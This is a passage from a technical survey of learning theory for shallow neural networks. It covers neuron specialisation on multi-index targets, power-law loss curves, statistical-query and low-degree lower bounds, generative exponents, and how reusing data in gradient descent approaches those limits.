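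Initial directions also determine how neurons specialise on the clustered inputs described earlier, where a different direction matters in each cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that each ReLU neuron starting from small random weights almost surely turns towards a combination of two coordinates, the one that identifies a cluster and the one that determines the label there. The theorem assumes training on the exact average loss and covers only the period when the network's output is still negligible.

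### Many abrupt steps and one smooth curve

In the result of Ren and colleagues, the loss associated with each direction plateaus and then drops suddenly. In practice, the loss of a large network tends to fall smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps. The two patterns are compatible if the target contains many directions of different strengths.

Let the strengths fall as $a_p = p^{-\beta}$ with β above ½. The network learns direction p at a time proportional to $p^\beta$, apart from small differences in the initial overlaps, and its loss then drops by $a_p^2 = p^{-2\beta}$. After p directions, the remaining loss is the sum of $q^{-2\beta}$ over all q above p, which is close to $p^{1-2\beta}/(2\beta-1)$. Writing p in terms of the time t gives

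$$\text{loss} \;\propto\; t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

The table shows the case β = 0.8, with an unlimited number of directions and time measured in units of the first drop.

| Directions learned | Time | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 100 | 40 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 1.2% |

The early steps are visible in the loss curve, but later ones are so small and frequent that the curve looks smooth, with the loss falling as $t^{-0.75}$. A network with $m$ neurons can learn roughly $m$ directions, so its loss levels off at about $m^{1-2\beta}$.

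The loss falls more slowly as a function of the number of examples n, at the rate $n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$, or $n^{-0.375}$ for β = 0.8. Learning weaker directions also requires a smaller step size, so a run with a larger budget should take smaller steps from the start.

Ren and colleagues checked the time exponent with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, training networks of several widths by gradient descent on the exact average loss, which removes sampling noise. The best loss for a given amount of computation, counted as neurons times steps, should fall as computation to the power −1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of directions. The loss follows a power law because the strengths were chosen to follow one. The theorem explains how abrupt and smooth learning can coexist, but whether the tasks in a real data set have such strengths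 has to be tested empirically.

### Competition when the weights start at ordinary size

Very small initial weights keep neurons from interacting early in training, but networks in practice start with larger weights. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) start each neuron with a weight vector of length about 1 and train with squared error and weight decay. All directions in the target have equal strength, and φ is an even function such as |z|, which a ReLU network computes when its neurons start in pairs w and −w.

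They prove that the loss still falls in order of Hermite degree, in three drops.

1. **The mean.** Let a neuron's *mass* be its squared length. The average mass is about 1 at the start and needs to be close to P for the network to fit the target's mean. It reaches this level in a time of order 1/P, while the neurons keep their directions.
2. **The subspace.** The fitted mean now holds the average mass nearly constant. Mass moves from irrelevant directions into the relevant subspace, in a time of order log d.
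3. **The directions.** Neurons that happen to be best aligned with a target direction turn towards it, in a time of order P, up to logarithms. They then gain mass at the expense of all the others.

The last two drops follow the same pattern, which resembles models of two species competing for one food supply. Let s be the useful mass, scaled so that 1 is a perfect fit, and let q be the competing mass. Both grow or shrink with the total error, but s also has an advantage of size κ(1 − s), so that

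$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{s} = -\kappa\,(1-s).$$

The ratio falls as long as s is below 1. Without weight decay, s approaches 1, the advantage fades, and q shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. Weight decay holds s slightly below 1, so a small advantage remains and q shrinks exponentially.

With initial weights of ordinary size, redundant neurons therefore first help to fit the mean and then lose their mass to the specialized neurons, whereas with tiny initial weights they never grow.

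In a simulation with 100 input coordinates, 20 directions, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, plain gradient descent went through the same stages. The theorem, by contrast, requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples, which for d = 1,000 means at least a billion of each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues say these bounds are not optimal. The theorem also adjusts the gradient flow during one short interval.

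The proof needs a large width to show that a finite network stays close to an idealised one. The idealised network is also finite, and it contains a copy of each real neuron for every sign flip of its coordinates and every reordering of the irrelevant coordinates. An infinitely wide network would be a poor reference because it always contains neurons that start out better aligned than any in the real network, and these learn sooner.

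### As many target neurons as input coordinates

In the results so far, the number of directions is much smaller than d or at most equal to it. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt let the number of target neurons k grow in proportion to d. The target's weight vectors are random, so any two are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt d$. If k is at least d, they span the whole input space, so there is no small subspace to find and the only task is to tell the target neurons apart.

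The trained network has the same width k, fixed second-layer weights and one new example per step. With step size η, it learns the linear part of the target in about d/η steps and the quadratic part in about d²/η steps. The loss then reaches a plateau. At this point the trained weight matrix W and the target's matrix $W^0$ satisfy

$$W^TW = W^{0T}W^0,$$

which determines W only up to a rotation that mixes the neurons. This is the ambiguity of the quadratic signal again, and individual overlaps are still of order $1/\sqrt d$.

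Components of degree above 2 account for only 3.3% of a ReLU neuron's variance. The loss plateaus at twice the corresponding value, because the network misses the target's high-degree components and its own misaligned high-degree components add an equal error. Formulas that track only two averages of the overlaps matched simulated loss curves up to the plateau for ReLU, ELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and tanh networks with 400 neurons and 100 inputs.

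Specialisation depends on the lowest degree r, from 3 up, that appears in the activation function. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt estimate that it begins after about

$$\frac{k^{\,r}}{(\log k)^{\,r-2}}$$

examples. A single neuron learning a single direction of information exponent r needs about $d^{\,r-1}$, so the wide target costs an extra factor of k. Each neuron has to pick out one target neuron from the summed output of k of them. The factor agrees with Ren and Lee's counts, since both $P\,d^{L-1}$ and $d\,P^{L-1}$ become $d^L$ when P equals d. The quadratic part no longer saves a power of d, because the subspace it reveals is the whole space.

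It still helps by a constant factor, an effect that Zhou, Barbier and Goldt call *quadratic shielding*. Random gradients push the weights away from satisfying the matrix equation above, and the fast quadratic dynamics push them back, so less noise accumulates. For the ReLU, they estimate that this allows a step size about 75 times larger.

The activation function also determines which pattern the neurons settle into.

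| Activation | r | Behaviour at specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | Neurons align with a target neuron or with its exact opposite |
| tanh | 3 | Some pairs of neurons point in opposite directions and cancel for a while, then all align correctly |
| ELU | 3 | Neurons align with the correct sign, and several may share one target neuron at first |

The ReLU case fails because all of ReLU's nonlinear parts are even, so the sign of a direction does not affect the growth. With fixed second-layer weights, the network cannot correct a wrong sign later and stays at a suboptimal solution.

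These results are calculations in the style of statistical physics. They assume that the overlaps stay jointly Gaussian until specialisation and that the fast dynamics confine the weights. The timing experiments used polynomial activations with r from 3 to 6 and networks up to k = d = 560. At a fixed step size of 0.1, the onset of specialisation followed the prediction for noise-free training, which grows as $k^{1+r/2}$ up to logarithms. The $k^r$ estimate applies when noise forces the step size down as k grows. Noise did not force it down at these sizes, so the runs do not directly test the extra factor.

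### The scale of a neuron's weights

Which neuron wins a direction can depend on how fast each neuron rotates, as well as on the initial overlaps. A ReLU neuron computes $a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$. Doubling $a$ and halving $w$ leaves this function unchanged, but changes how the neuron learns. The gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $a$, and a given change in $w$ turns a short vector further than a long one, so the neuron rotates at a speed proportional to $a/\|w\|$. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, keeps the imbalance $a^2 - \|w\|^2$ constant throughout training.

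Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, uses this in a test where eight neurons start with the same direction and the same contribution, a‖w‖ = 1/8, and learn a target that is a single ReLU neuron. When all eight have the same imbalance, they remain identical and share the target equally.

If one neuron instead has an imbalance of +32 and the other seven have −32, the initial function is unchanged. The first neuron has a/‖w‖ = 256 and the others 1/256, so it rotates about 65,000 times faster under the same pull. It aligns with the target and comes to produce the whole output, while each of the others' contributions goes to zero. Both networks end up computing the same function.

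Wang proves that the slow neurons do not align later and share the target, which the fast neuron's head start alone would not rule out. As the fast neuron fits the target, the error that drives the other neurons decays exponentially, and their total remaining rotation is at most of order 1/D², where D is the size of the imbalance. They keep pointing in the wrong direction, so the best fit gives them no weight.

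The proof requires a large enough D for the given number of neurons and an initial angle of at most 60 degrees to the target. It covers training on the exact average loss with gradient flow or small gradient steps. Wang also tested two target neurons in 10 dimensions, with eight neurons that started in different directions. In all 20 random repetitions, moving the positive imbalance from neurons 1 and 4 to neurons 2 and 3 changed which neurons learned the targets. When both neurons with positive imbalance started nearer the same target, other neurons could keep part of the second target. Weight decay weakens the effect because it shrinks the imbalance exponentially.

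### Neurons as a distribution

The mean-field limit introduced earlier avoids the question of which neuron does what. It describes the network by a probability distribution ν over neurons,

$$f_\nu(x) = \int a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)\,d\nu(a,w),$$

and specialisation then means that ν concentrates around the relevant directions. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, analyse gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to every neuron at every step. In the long run, this training minimises the training error plus λ times a term that penalises concentrated distributions. The number λ, called the temperature, sets the amount of noise.

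Despite the penalty, ν forms a spike near each hidden direction when λ is small, with a sharp transition at λ of order 1. With N training examples, the squared prediction error is of order d/N for one hidden direction and Md/N for M of them, up to logarithmic factors. These rates match the earlier count of how many numbers are needed to specify the directions.

The rates hold for neurons confined to the unit sphere whose activation function matches the link function. Shang and colleagues give counterexamples in which the rates fail for networks without biases because the two functions don't match. The rates also describe the distribution of neurons at the end of training, with d fixed while N grows, so they don't cover the long search from a random start, whose length grows as a power of d.

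### Width, and directions that are not at right angles

The results differ in how many neurons they allow and in what they assume about the target.

| Result | Target directions | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and Lee | P at right angles, equal strengths, P at most d | About P, up to logarithms |
| Ren and colleagues | P at right angles, unequal strengths, P at most a small power of d | About P log P |
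| Zhou, Xu and colleagues | P at right angles, equal strengths, P a power of log d | At least d³ |
| Zhou, Barbier and Goldt | k random directions, k proportional to d | k |
| Wang | One | Any fixed number |
| Shang and colleagues | One or several, d fixed | A distribution of neurons |
| Zhou and Ge | Separated by a minimum angle | A number set by the target alone |

Right angles between the directions simplify the proofs because a neuron that aligns with one direction then has no overlap with the rest, but they do not guarantee that neurons will align with single directions. For a target made of two ReLU neurons at right angles, the average product of a unit ReLU neuron's output and the label is 0.66 when the neuron points along one of the two directions and 0.76 when it points halfway between them. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that two target neurons at a general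 angle always jointly turn a neuron towards their bisector, unless the neuron already points exactly along the bisector or opposite to it. The neurons separate only once they reduce each other's error. Even activation functions and paired initializations remove the linear part of the ReLU, which is the main source of this pull towards the bisector.

Zhou and Ge need only a minimum angle between target directions, and their target may have more neurons than the relevant subspace has dimensions. Weight decay is essential to their proof of exact alignment because, without it, neurons with similar directions and opposite signs could cancel each other instead of disappearing.

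Ren and Lee note that learning from a random start is hard in general when the directions are far from perpendicular. They conjecture an exception for targets in which different degrees reveal different directions, because online SGD could then learn the directions one after another.

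## Limits on efficient algorithms, and how reusing data approaches them

Online SGD needs about d² examples to learn the link function z³ − 3z. Smoothing the loss reduces this to about $d^{3/2}$, but a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information. Either a better algorithm can close this gap, or every fast algorithm needs more than order d examples. To find out which, theorists prove lower bounds for whole classes of algorithms, including algorithms not yet devised.

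### Learning from noisy averages

A *statistical query algorithm* uses averages over the data distribution rather than individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives the average of φ with an error of up to a tolerance τ. An adversary may choose the errors. A *correlational* statistical query algorithm can query only averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$.

Gradient descent on the squared loss resembles the correlational kind. For a network f with weights θ,

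$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\nabla_\theta f(x)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla_\theta f(x)],$$

and only the last term involves the label.

In their 2022 paper on one large gradient step, Damian and colleagues also proved a bound for such algorithms. For every degree k there is a class of degree-k polynomials, each depending on one direction, that a correlational algorithm with q queries can learn only if the tolerance is at most

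$$\tau \le \Big(\frac{\log(qd)}{d}\Big)^{k/4}.$$

When the tolerance τ is large, each query can rule out only a small fraction of the candidate directions. Suppose the candidate labels are $h_k(u \cdot x)$ for many random directions u. Two random directions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, so their labels have a correlation ε of about $d^{-k/2}$. A single function φ with average square 1 can have a correlation above $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ with at most 2/ε of these nearly uncorrelated labels. If τ is at least $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, the adversary can therefore answer zero to every query, and each answer rules out at most 2/ε candidates. For k = 3 and d = 1,000 that is about 63,000, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions exceeds any fixed power of d. The algorithm makes progress only once τ falls to about $\sqrt\varepsilon = d^{-k/4}$.

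An average over n real examples has a typical error of $1/\sqrt n$. Setting this equal to τ gives

$$n \approx d^{k/2},$$

which is about 32,000 examples for k = 3 in 1,000 dimensions. Smoothed SGD reaches this number, so no correlational method should do much better. Damian and colleagues call the last step a heuristic, because sampling errors are random and the theorem allows adversarial ones.

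### Transforming the labels

A learner that holds the data can do something a correlational algorithm cannot: it can replace each label y by some function T(y) before averaging. For $y = z^3 - 3z$, the label itself is uncorrelated with the hidden coordinate, since $\mathbb{E}[yz] = 3 - 3 = 0$. For the cube of the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3z] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^{10} - 9z^8 + 27z^6 - 27z^4\big] = 945 - 945 + 405 - 81 = 324.$$

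The average of $y^3x$ is therefore $324u$, so Brillinger's estimator finds the direction when applied to cubed labels. Cubing lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1 and the number of examples needed from about $d^{3/2}$ to about $d$.

Thresholding the labels works better than cubing them, because a few extreme labels dominate the average of the cubes. With cubing, the noise in the estimate is as long as the signal at roughly 110d examples, which gives an overlap of about 0.7. Thresholding works because z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z > 2 and is below −2 only when z < −2. Adding the inputs whose labels are above 2 and subtracting those whose labels are below −2 therefore gives a sum that points along u. This sum uses fewer than 5% of the examples, but it reaches an overlap of 0.7 with about 4d examples in total.

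For some labels, no transformation creates a correlation with z. One example is the degree-4 Hermite polynomial $y = z^4 - 6z^2 + 3$, which takes the same value at z and −z, as does any function of it. Squaring this label does create a degree-2 part, with $\mathbb{E}[y^2(z^2-1)] = 192$, so Li's principal Hessian directions succeed on the squared labels with a number of examples proportional to d.

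Bruna and Hsu trace the idea to Li's inverse regression and to a 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka. That algorithm learns any noise-free polynomial of a few directions from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the polynomial's information exponent.

### The generative exponent

How far can transformations go? Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, answer this by turning the regression around. Fix a label value y and look at the distribution of the hidden coordinate z among the examples with that label. For each degree k, define

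$$\zeta_k(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_k(z)\,\big|\,y\big].$$

If the label contained no information about z, every $\zeta_k$ with k ≥ 1 would be zero. The *generative exponent* $k^\star$ is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which $\zeta_k$ is not identically zero. It equals the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, and applying $\zeta_{k^\star}$ to the labels achieves this minimum. Transforming the labels, with or without added randomness, cannot lower $k^\star$.

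For a polynomial link function, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. Functions with a larger k* exist but take some design. In the example $y = z^2e^{-z^2}$, a typical label fits four values of z, namely ±a and ±b with a < 1 < b. Dividing the Gaussian density by the slope of the link function shows that each value has a conditional probability proportional to $1/|1-z^2|$. The average of $z^2 - 1$ given the label is then proportional to

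$$\frac{a^2-1}{|1-a^2|} + \frac{b^2-1}{|1-b^2|} = -1 + 1 = 0,$$

whatever the label. Degree 2 therefore gives no information even after conditioning. Odd degrees cancel by symmetry, and k* = 4. Damian and colleagues show that smooth, bounded link functions exist for every value of k*.

A statistical query algorithm that makes polynomially many queries of any form provably needs answers as accurate as averages over about $d^{k^\star/2}$ examples. No method can succeed with fewer than order $d$ examples. The table gives these numbers for $d = 1{,}000$, without constants and logarithms.

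| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Correlational queries | Any statistical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3 - 3z$ | 3 | 1 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^4 - 6z^2 + 3$ | 4 | 2 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| $He_6(z)$ | 6 | 2 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | 1 million | 1 million |
| $z\,\xi$, with ξ independent Gaussian noise | none | 2 | impossible | 1,000 |

In the last row, the average label is zero for every z, so correlational methods get no signal, but the average of the squared label is z².

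A polynomial-time algorithm reaches the numbers in the last column by transforming the labels with a version of $\zeta_{k^\star}$ and applying the partial trace, the classical calculation that smoothing reduces to. With about $d^{k^\star/2}$ examples, it takes time of order $d^{k^\star/2+1}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $z^2e^{-z^2}$ in 1,000 dimensions, a search through all directions needs on the order of a thousand examples, and the best known fast algorithm needs on the order of a million.

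### Theorems about classes, and a conjecture about all algorithms

Statistical query bounds don't cover methods that look at individual examples. A separate family, the *low-degree* bounds, covers tests that do. Such a test decides whether the labels depend on a hidden direction or are independent of the inputs. It computes a polynomial in the input coordinates of all n examples, with coefficients that may depend on the labels in any way, and compares the result with a threshold.

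Damian and colleagues prove that if n is smaller than $d^{k^\star/2}$ by any fixed power of d, no polynomial of degree up to $(\log d)^2$ passes this test. Each such polynomial's average differs between the two cases by much less than its random fluctuations. Anyone who could find the direction could also pass the test, so the bound also applies to finding the direction.

Polynomials of degree slightly above log d matter because they can express many fast methods. For instance, running log d rounds of power iteration on a matrix built from the data amounts to evaluating a polynomial of about that degree. Under the *low-degree conjecture*, if these polynomials fail on a noise-tolerant problem of this kind, so does every polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem covers only the polynomials, so the conclusion that no fast algorithm learns $z^2e^{-z^2}$ from far fewer than d² examples follows only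 if the conjecture holds for this problem.

The bound also describes a trade between data and computing time. With polynomials of degree D, which take up to about $d^D$ operations to evaluate, it falls to

$$n \approx \frac{d^{k^\star/2}}{D^{\,k^\star/2-1}}.$$

For k* = 4, using a tenth as many examples would therefore require a degree ten times higher. Damian and colleagues believe that this trade-off is achievable, because algorithms for the closely related problem of finding a hidden direction in a noisy tensor achieve it.

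The conjecture has known exceptions, which explain the condition about noise. Without label noise, lattice-reduction algorithms, which search for exact integer relations between numbers, find the hidden direction for certain periodic link functions from fewer examples than the bounds require. They also solve noise-free phase retrieval at the information limit. With noise, however, under a standard assumption from cryptography, there is a periodic link function that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from any number of examples.

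In 2025, Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues disproved a formal version of the general conjecture by constructing artificial problems on which low-degree polynomials fail but much faster noise-tolerant algorithms succeed. These problems are not index models, and the counterexamples do not give a faster way to learn one. They do make the bounds weaker evidence about algorithms outside the class the bounds cover. The network results discussed below approach or match the $d^{k^\star/2}$ bound, and none beats it.

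### Several directions

With several hidden directions, a learner can use the ones it has found to look for the rest. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, account for this by defining the exponent step by step. Each step starts with the span S of the directions found so far and treats the pair (y, input's coordinates in S) as an enlarged label. It finds the lowest degree at which the remaining coordinates depend on this label, then adds the directions revealed at that degree to S. The *generative leap* is the largest degree found at any step.

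Take three directions and the label sign(z₁z₂z₃). It has only two values, so every transformation amounts to shifting and rescaling it, and the generative leap is 3. About $d^{3/2}$ examples are necessary for low-degree methods. Now change the label to

$$y = z_1^2 + \mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3).$$

The learner can find the direction of z₁ from the square at degree 2. It can then subtract the square and multiply by the sign of z₁ to obtain sign(z₂z₃), which is again a degree-2 problem. The generative leap is therefore 2, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

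Damian and colleagues prove a low-degree lower bound of $d^{k^\star/2}$, where k* is now the generative leap, and give an algorithm that matches it, again with d as the minimum. The partial trace no longer works, because for perpendicular directions it averages to zero. For a leap of degree k, the algorithm instead arranges the degree-k Hermite products of each input into a matrix $\phi(x_i)$ with d rows and forms

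$$U_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} K(y_i,y_j)\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_j)^T.$$

The number $K(y_i,y_j)$ measures how similar two labels are, for example through a Gaussian function of their difference. The leading eigenvectors estimate the new directions. For k = 1, the method compares the inputs of examples with similar labels.

The method is efficient for two reasons. A kernel K represents infinitely many label transformations at once, so the method works without knowing the link function or guessing a transformation. The sum also omits the terms with i = j, whose noise would otherwise raise the number of examples needed to $d^{(2k-1)/3}$. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, that would be 10 million examples instead of a million.

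Most familiar targets have a generative leap of at most 2, including all polynomials, intersections of half-spaces, and continuous piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks of any depth with biases. When a target's generative leap is higher, applying almost any linear map to the relevant coordinates before the link function lowers it to 2 or less. For example, the label sign(z₁z₂z₃) is hard because its three directions are exactly perpendicular. Tilting these directions typically gives the label a lower-degree component, though a small tilt gives only a small component.

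These results track powers of d and leave the constants open. Damian and colleagues give a warning example with r directions:

$$y = z_1^2 + \dots + z_{r-1}^2 + \mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2\cdots z_r).$$

A learner can recover only the span of the first r − 1 directions from the squares, for the reason given in the discussion of specialisation. To use the sign term, it has to know the individual directions inside that span. The generative leap is still 2, but Damian and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed is at least of order d times an exponential in r.

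### What statistical queries miss about SGD

None of these theorems is about SGD as used in practice. The error in a real stochastic gradient is the difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient, so it depends on the data and the current weights, and no adversary chooses it. Barzilai and Shamir argue that bounds based on statistical queries can therefore mislead. Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities, which no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn, and other researchers have built a highly artificial network on which SGD learns them too. Assuming adversarial errors also makes the predictions too pessimistic in several standard estimation problems.

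Their own lower bound of about $d^{k-1}$ examples, described earlier, avoids the issue by analysing the weights as a random walk. It exceeds the correlational $d^{k/2}$ bound when k is above 2. They use the same method to prove that ordinary SGD cannot train a two-layer network to learn periodic link functions from polynomially many examples in d. Previously, this had been shown only with statistical query arguments.

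The argument requires a new example at each step. This example is independent of the current weights, so the noise keeps pushing them in directions unrelated to u. Reusing an example breaks this independence.

### Two steps on the same example

Consider one neuron σ(w · x) with the correlation loss, a step size η, and a single example (x, y). The first step gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta\,y\,\sigma'(w_0 \cdot x)\,x.$$

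Now compute the neuron's input on the same example. The squared length of x is close to d, so with η = c/d,

$$w_1 \cdot x \approx w_0 \cdot x + c\,y\,\sigma'(w_0 \cdot x).$$

The label has entered the neuron's input, and by an amount that does not shrink as d grows. The second gradient step adds η times $y\,\sigma'(w_1 \cdot x)\,x$. Writing s = w₀ · x and expanding in powers of c gives

$$y\,\sigma'(w_1 \cdot x)\,x \approx \Big[y\,\sigma'(s) + c\,y^2\sigma'(s)\sigma''(s) + \tfrac{c^2}{2}\,y^3\sigma'(s)^2\sigma'''(s) + \dots\Big]x.$$

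The squared and cubed labels appear without any change to the loss. For $y = z^3 - 3z$, the cubed term has an average component along $u$ of about $324 \cdot \frac{c^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(s)^2\sigma'''(s)]$, because $s$ is almost independent of $z$ at a random start. This component pulls the neuron towards $u$ with a strength that does not depend on the neuron's tiny initial overlap with $u$.

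The effect disappears on a fresh example x′. The inner product of two independent inputs is about $\sqrt d$, so the first step changes w · x′ by about $c/\sqrt d$, and this change is unrelated to the label y′.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) discovered this mechanism in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They study full gradient steps on one batch of n examples, with n proportional to d. They prove that two steps on the same batch give the first layer a constant overlap with every direction v for which some polynomial F of the label satisfies $\mathbb{E}[F(y)\,(v \cdot x)] \neq 0$. The proof assumes that the activation function is smooth and that none of its derivatives vanishes at zero.

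If no transformation of this kind works for any relevant direction, no fixed number of steps is enough. This is the case for symmetric targets such as z², because the label doesn't change when z changes sign. In simulations with d = 5,000 and n = 15,000, a single ReLU neuron found the direction of the degree-3 Hermite polynomial in two steps when it reused one batch, but learned nothing from fresh batches. It failed on the degree-4 polynomial in both cases.

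The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that gradient training on the squared loss needs about $d^{\ell/2}$ examples for a target with leap exponent ℓ, even when data is reused. The correlational bound, which had seemed to support the conjecture, does not apply to reused data because the gradient is no longer an average of the label times a function that is independent of the label.

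### From a first overlap to a trained network

A constant overlap after two steps does not guarantee a small prediction error. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, prove that the error becomes small when the labels depend on a single direction. They show that for any polynomial link function, some power of the label has information exponent at most 2, or 1 if the polynomial is not even. The power needed depends on the polynomial's degree.

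The algorithm takes two steps on each example, pulls the neuron most of the way back to where it was before those steps, and moves on to a new example. Pulling back helps because rescaling the weights to length 1 introduces an error that shrinks with the square of the distance moved, while the signal shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so shorter moves improve the ratio of signal to error. The neurons have randomly chosen polynomial activations, so that some of them contain the right power of the label. About d examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the overlap close to 1, and a separate fit of the second layer then learns the link function. The constants grow exponentially with the degree of the polynomial.

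In a more ordinary experiment, they also trained 1,024 ReLU neurons to learn the degree-3 Hermite polynomial with the squared loss. Gradient descent reached a low test error after 16,384 steps on a fixed set of roughly d examples. Online SGD with batches of eight did not even reach weak recovery, though it used on the order of d² examples.

For link functions with a generative exponent $k^\star$ of 3 or more, Lee and colleagues prove that about $d^{k^\star-1}$ examples are enough. This is the online SGD rate with the generative exponent in place of the information exponent.

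### How large the steps must be

The step size matters because the term with the (i + 1)-th power of the label in the expansion above carries a factor $c^i$. For $z^3 - 3z$, the cubed-label term has strength about $c^2$, and the untransformed-label term has strength about $\rho^2$, or $1/d$ at a random start. By this rough estimate, the cubed label dominates only if $c$ is well above $1/\sqrt d$, which requires a step size well above $d^{-3/2}$. The proofs for online SGD use steps of about that size when $k = 3$, so reusing examples with even smaller steps would gain little.

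*From Information to Generative Exponent* (ICML 2025) treats this as a phase transition for a general class of gradient methods that includes online SGD and batch reuse. The number of examples needed depends on the information exponent when the learning rate is small and on the generative exponent when it is large. The paper concludes that the learning rate matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Theories that take the step size to zero therefore miss this advantage of reuse, at least when training lasts only a few passes.

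### Many passes over the same data

The two-step mechanism is a limited argument for reusing data, because changing the loss function and using fresh examples would transform the labels just as well. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, then look for a benefit of reuse that no change of loss explains. They choose even link functions, for which every label transformation leaves the exponent at 2 or more and online SGD needs about d log d examples.

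For the plain quadratic z², reuse brings no gain with the correlation loss. Gradient descent on the full data set, with the weight vector kept at length 1, is then power iteration on

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^T.$$

In this matrix the hidden direction has an eigenvalue of about 6. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and the example with that label produces an eigenvalue of about 4d log n / n. When n is much smaller than d log d, the eigenvalues from such extreme examples are larger than the hidden direction's, and the neuron turns towards those examples.

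Truncating the quadratic at a fixed value, in both the labels and the neuron, removes these outliers. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training then reaches weak recovery with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD with the same truncated function still needs about d log d examples. The SGD lower bound assumes step sizes of at most order 1/d. They also prove that, with the squared loss and small initial weights, about log d steps on a number of examples proportional to d recover the direction exactly.

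In 1,000 dimensions, log d is about 7, and unknown constants can easily be as large. The separation is therefore mainly of theoretical interest. It shows that repeated passes over the data can extract information that one pass cannot, with the same activation function and loss.

### Close to the limit with several directions

Zhang and colleagues, whose power-iteration analysis of repeated steps appeared earlier, extend the near-optimal rate to several directions. Their network learns a polynomial of r directions with error tending to zero, using about d examples and about d² time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. The time is also close to optimal, because reading d examples with d coordinates each takes d² operations.

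The result depends on the loss function, which plays the part of the label transformation. Near zero output, each example enters the gradient through $\ell'(0,y)$, the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. For the squared loss this is the label itself, up to a factor. For the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, it is the label with a cap on its size. The theorem requires that the matrix

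$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(0,y)\,xx^T\big]$$

has rank r, so that every relevant direction shows up at degree 2.

The degree-4 Hermite polynomial does not satisfy this condition with the squared loss, but it can with the Huber loss, because capping the large labels leaves a degree-2 part. The polynomial z³ − 3z fails the condition with every loss that treats positive and negative errors alike, because its transformed labels remain odd functions of z, which have no degree-2 part. This theorem therefore does not cover z³ − 3z under the usual losses, even though its generative exponent is the lowest possible, but the two-step argument does.

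The other conditions are milder, such as an activation function that behaves like a quadratic near zero. But the rank condition also excludes targets whose directions appear only after the learner has found others. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know whether their method extends to such generative staircases.

### Generative exponents of 3 and above

For harder link functions, the method of Lee and colleagues needs more examples than the partial trace. At $k^\star = 4$ and d = 1,000, reuse with plain steps needs about d³ examples, or a billion, while the partial trace needs about d², or a million. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, remove this difference with a gradient-based method for two-layer networks. It achieves strong recovery from about $d^{k^\star/2}$ examples, or d if that is larger, for every generative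 exponent and without knowledge of the link function.

The method combines two remedies that earlier work had used separately. It changes the gradient, either through the loss or by reusing data, which transforms the labels so that the exponent drops to k*. It then perturbs the weights to average out noise, as in the smoothed loss. In experiments on $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples needed for a given overlap grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. Standard training does not include this perturbation, so the theorem shows what gradients on a two-layer network can achieve, but not that standard training achieves it.

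If the hidden direction has only $s$ nonzero coordinates, with $s$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$, a perturbation adapted to this structure further lowers the requirement to about $s^{k^\star}$ examples. Chen and colleagues prove a matching statistical query lower bound. With ten nonzero coordinates out of 1,000 and $k^\star = 4$, the requirement falls from about a million examples to about 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

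## Exact calculations when examples are proportional to dimension

A spectral method and a single neuron can both learn phase retrieval from a number of examples n proportional to the input dimension d. A rate stated as a power of d is the same for both, even if one needs half an example per input coordinate and the other needs six. To calculate such constants, theorists let n and d grow together while the ratio δ = n/d stays fixed, a setting called *proportional asymptotics*. The averages that describe learning then settle to fixed values, and theorists look for the δ at which weak recovery starts.

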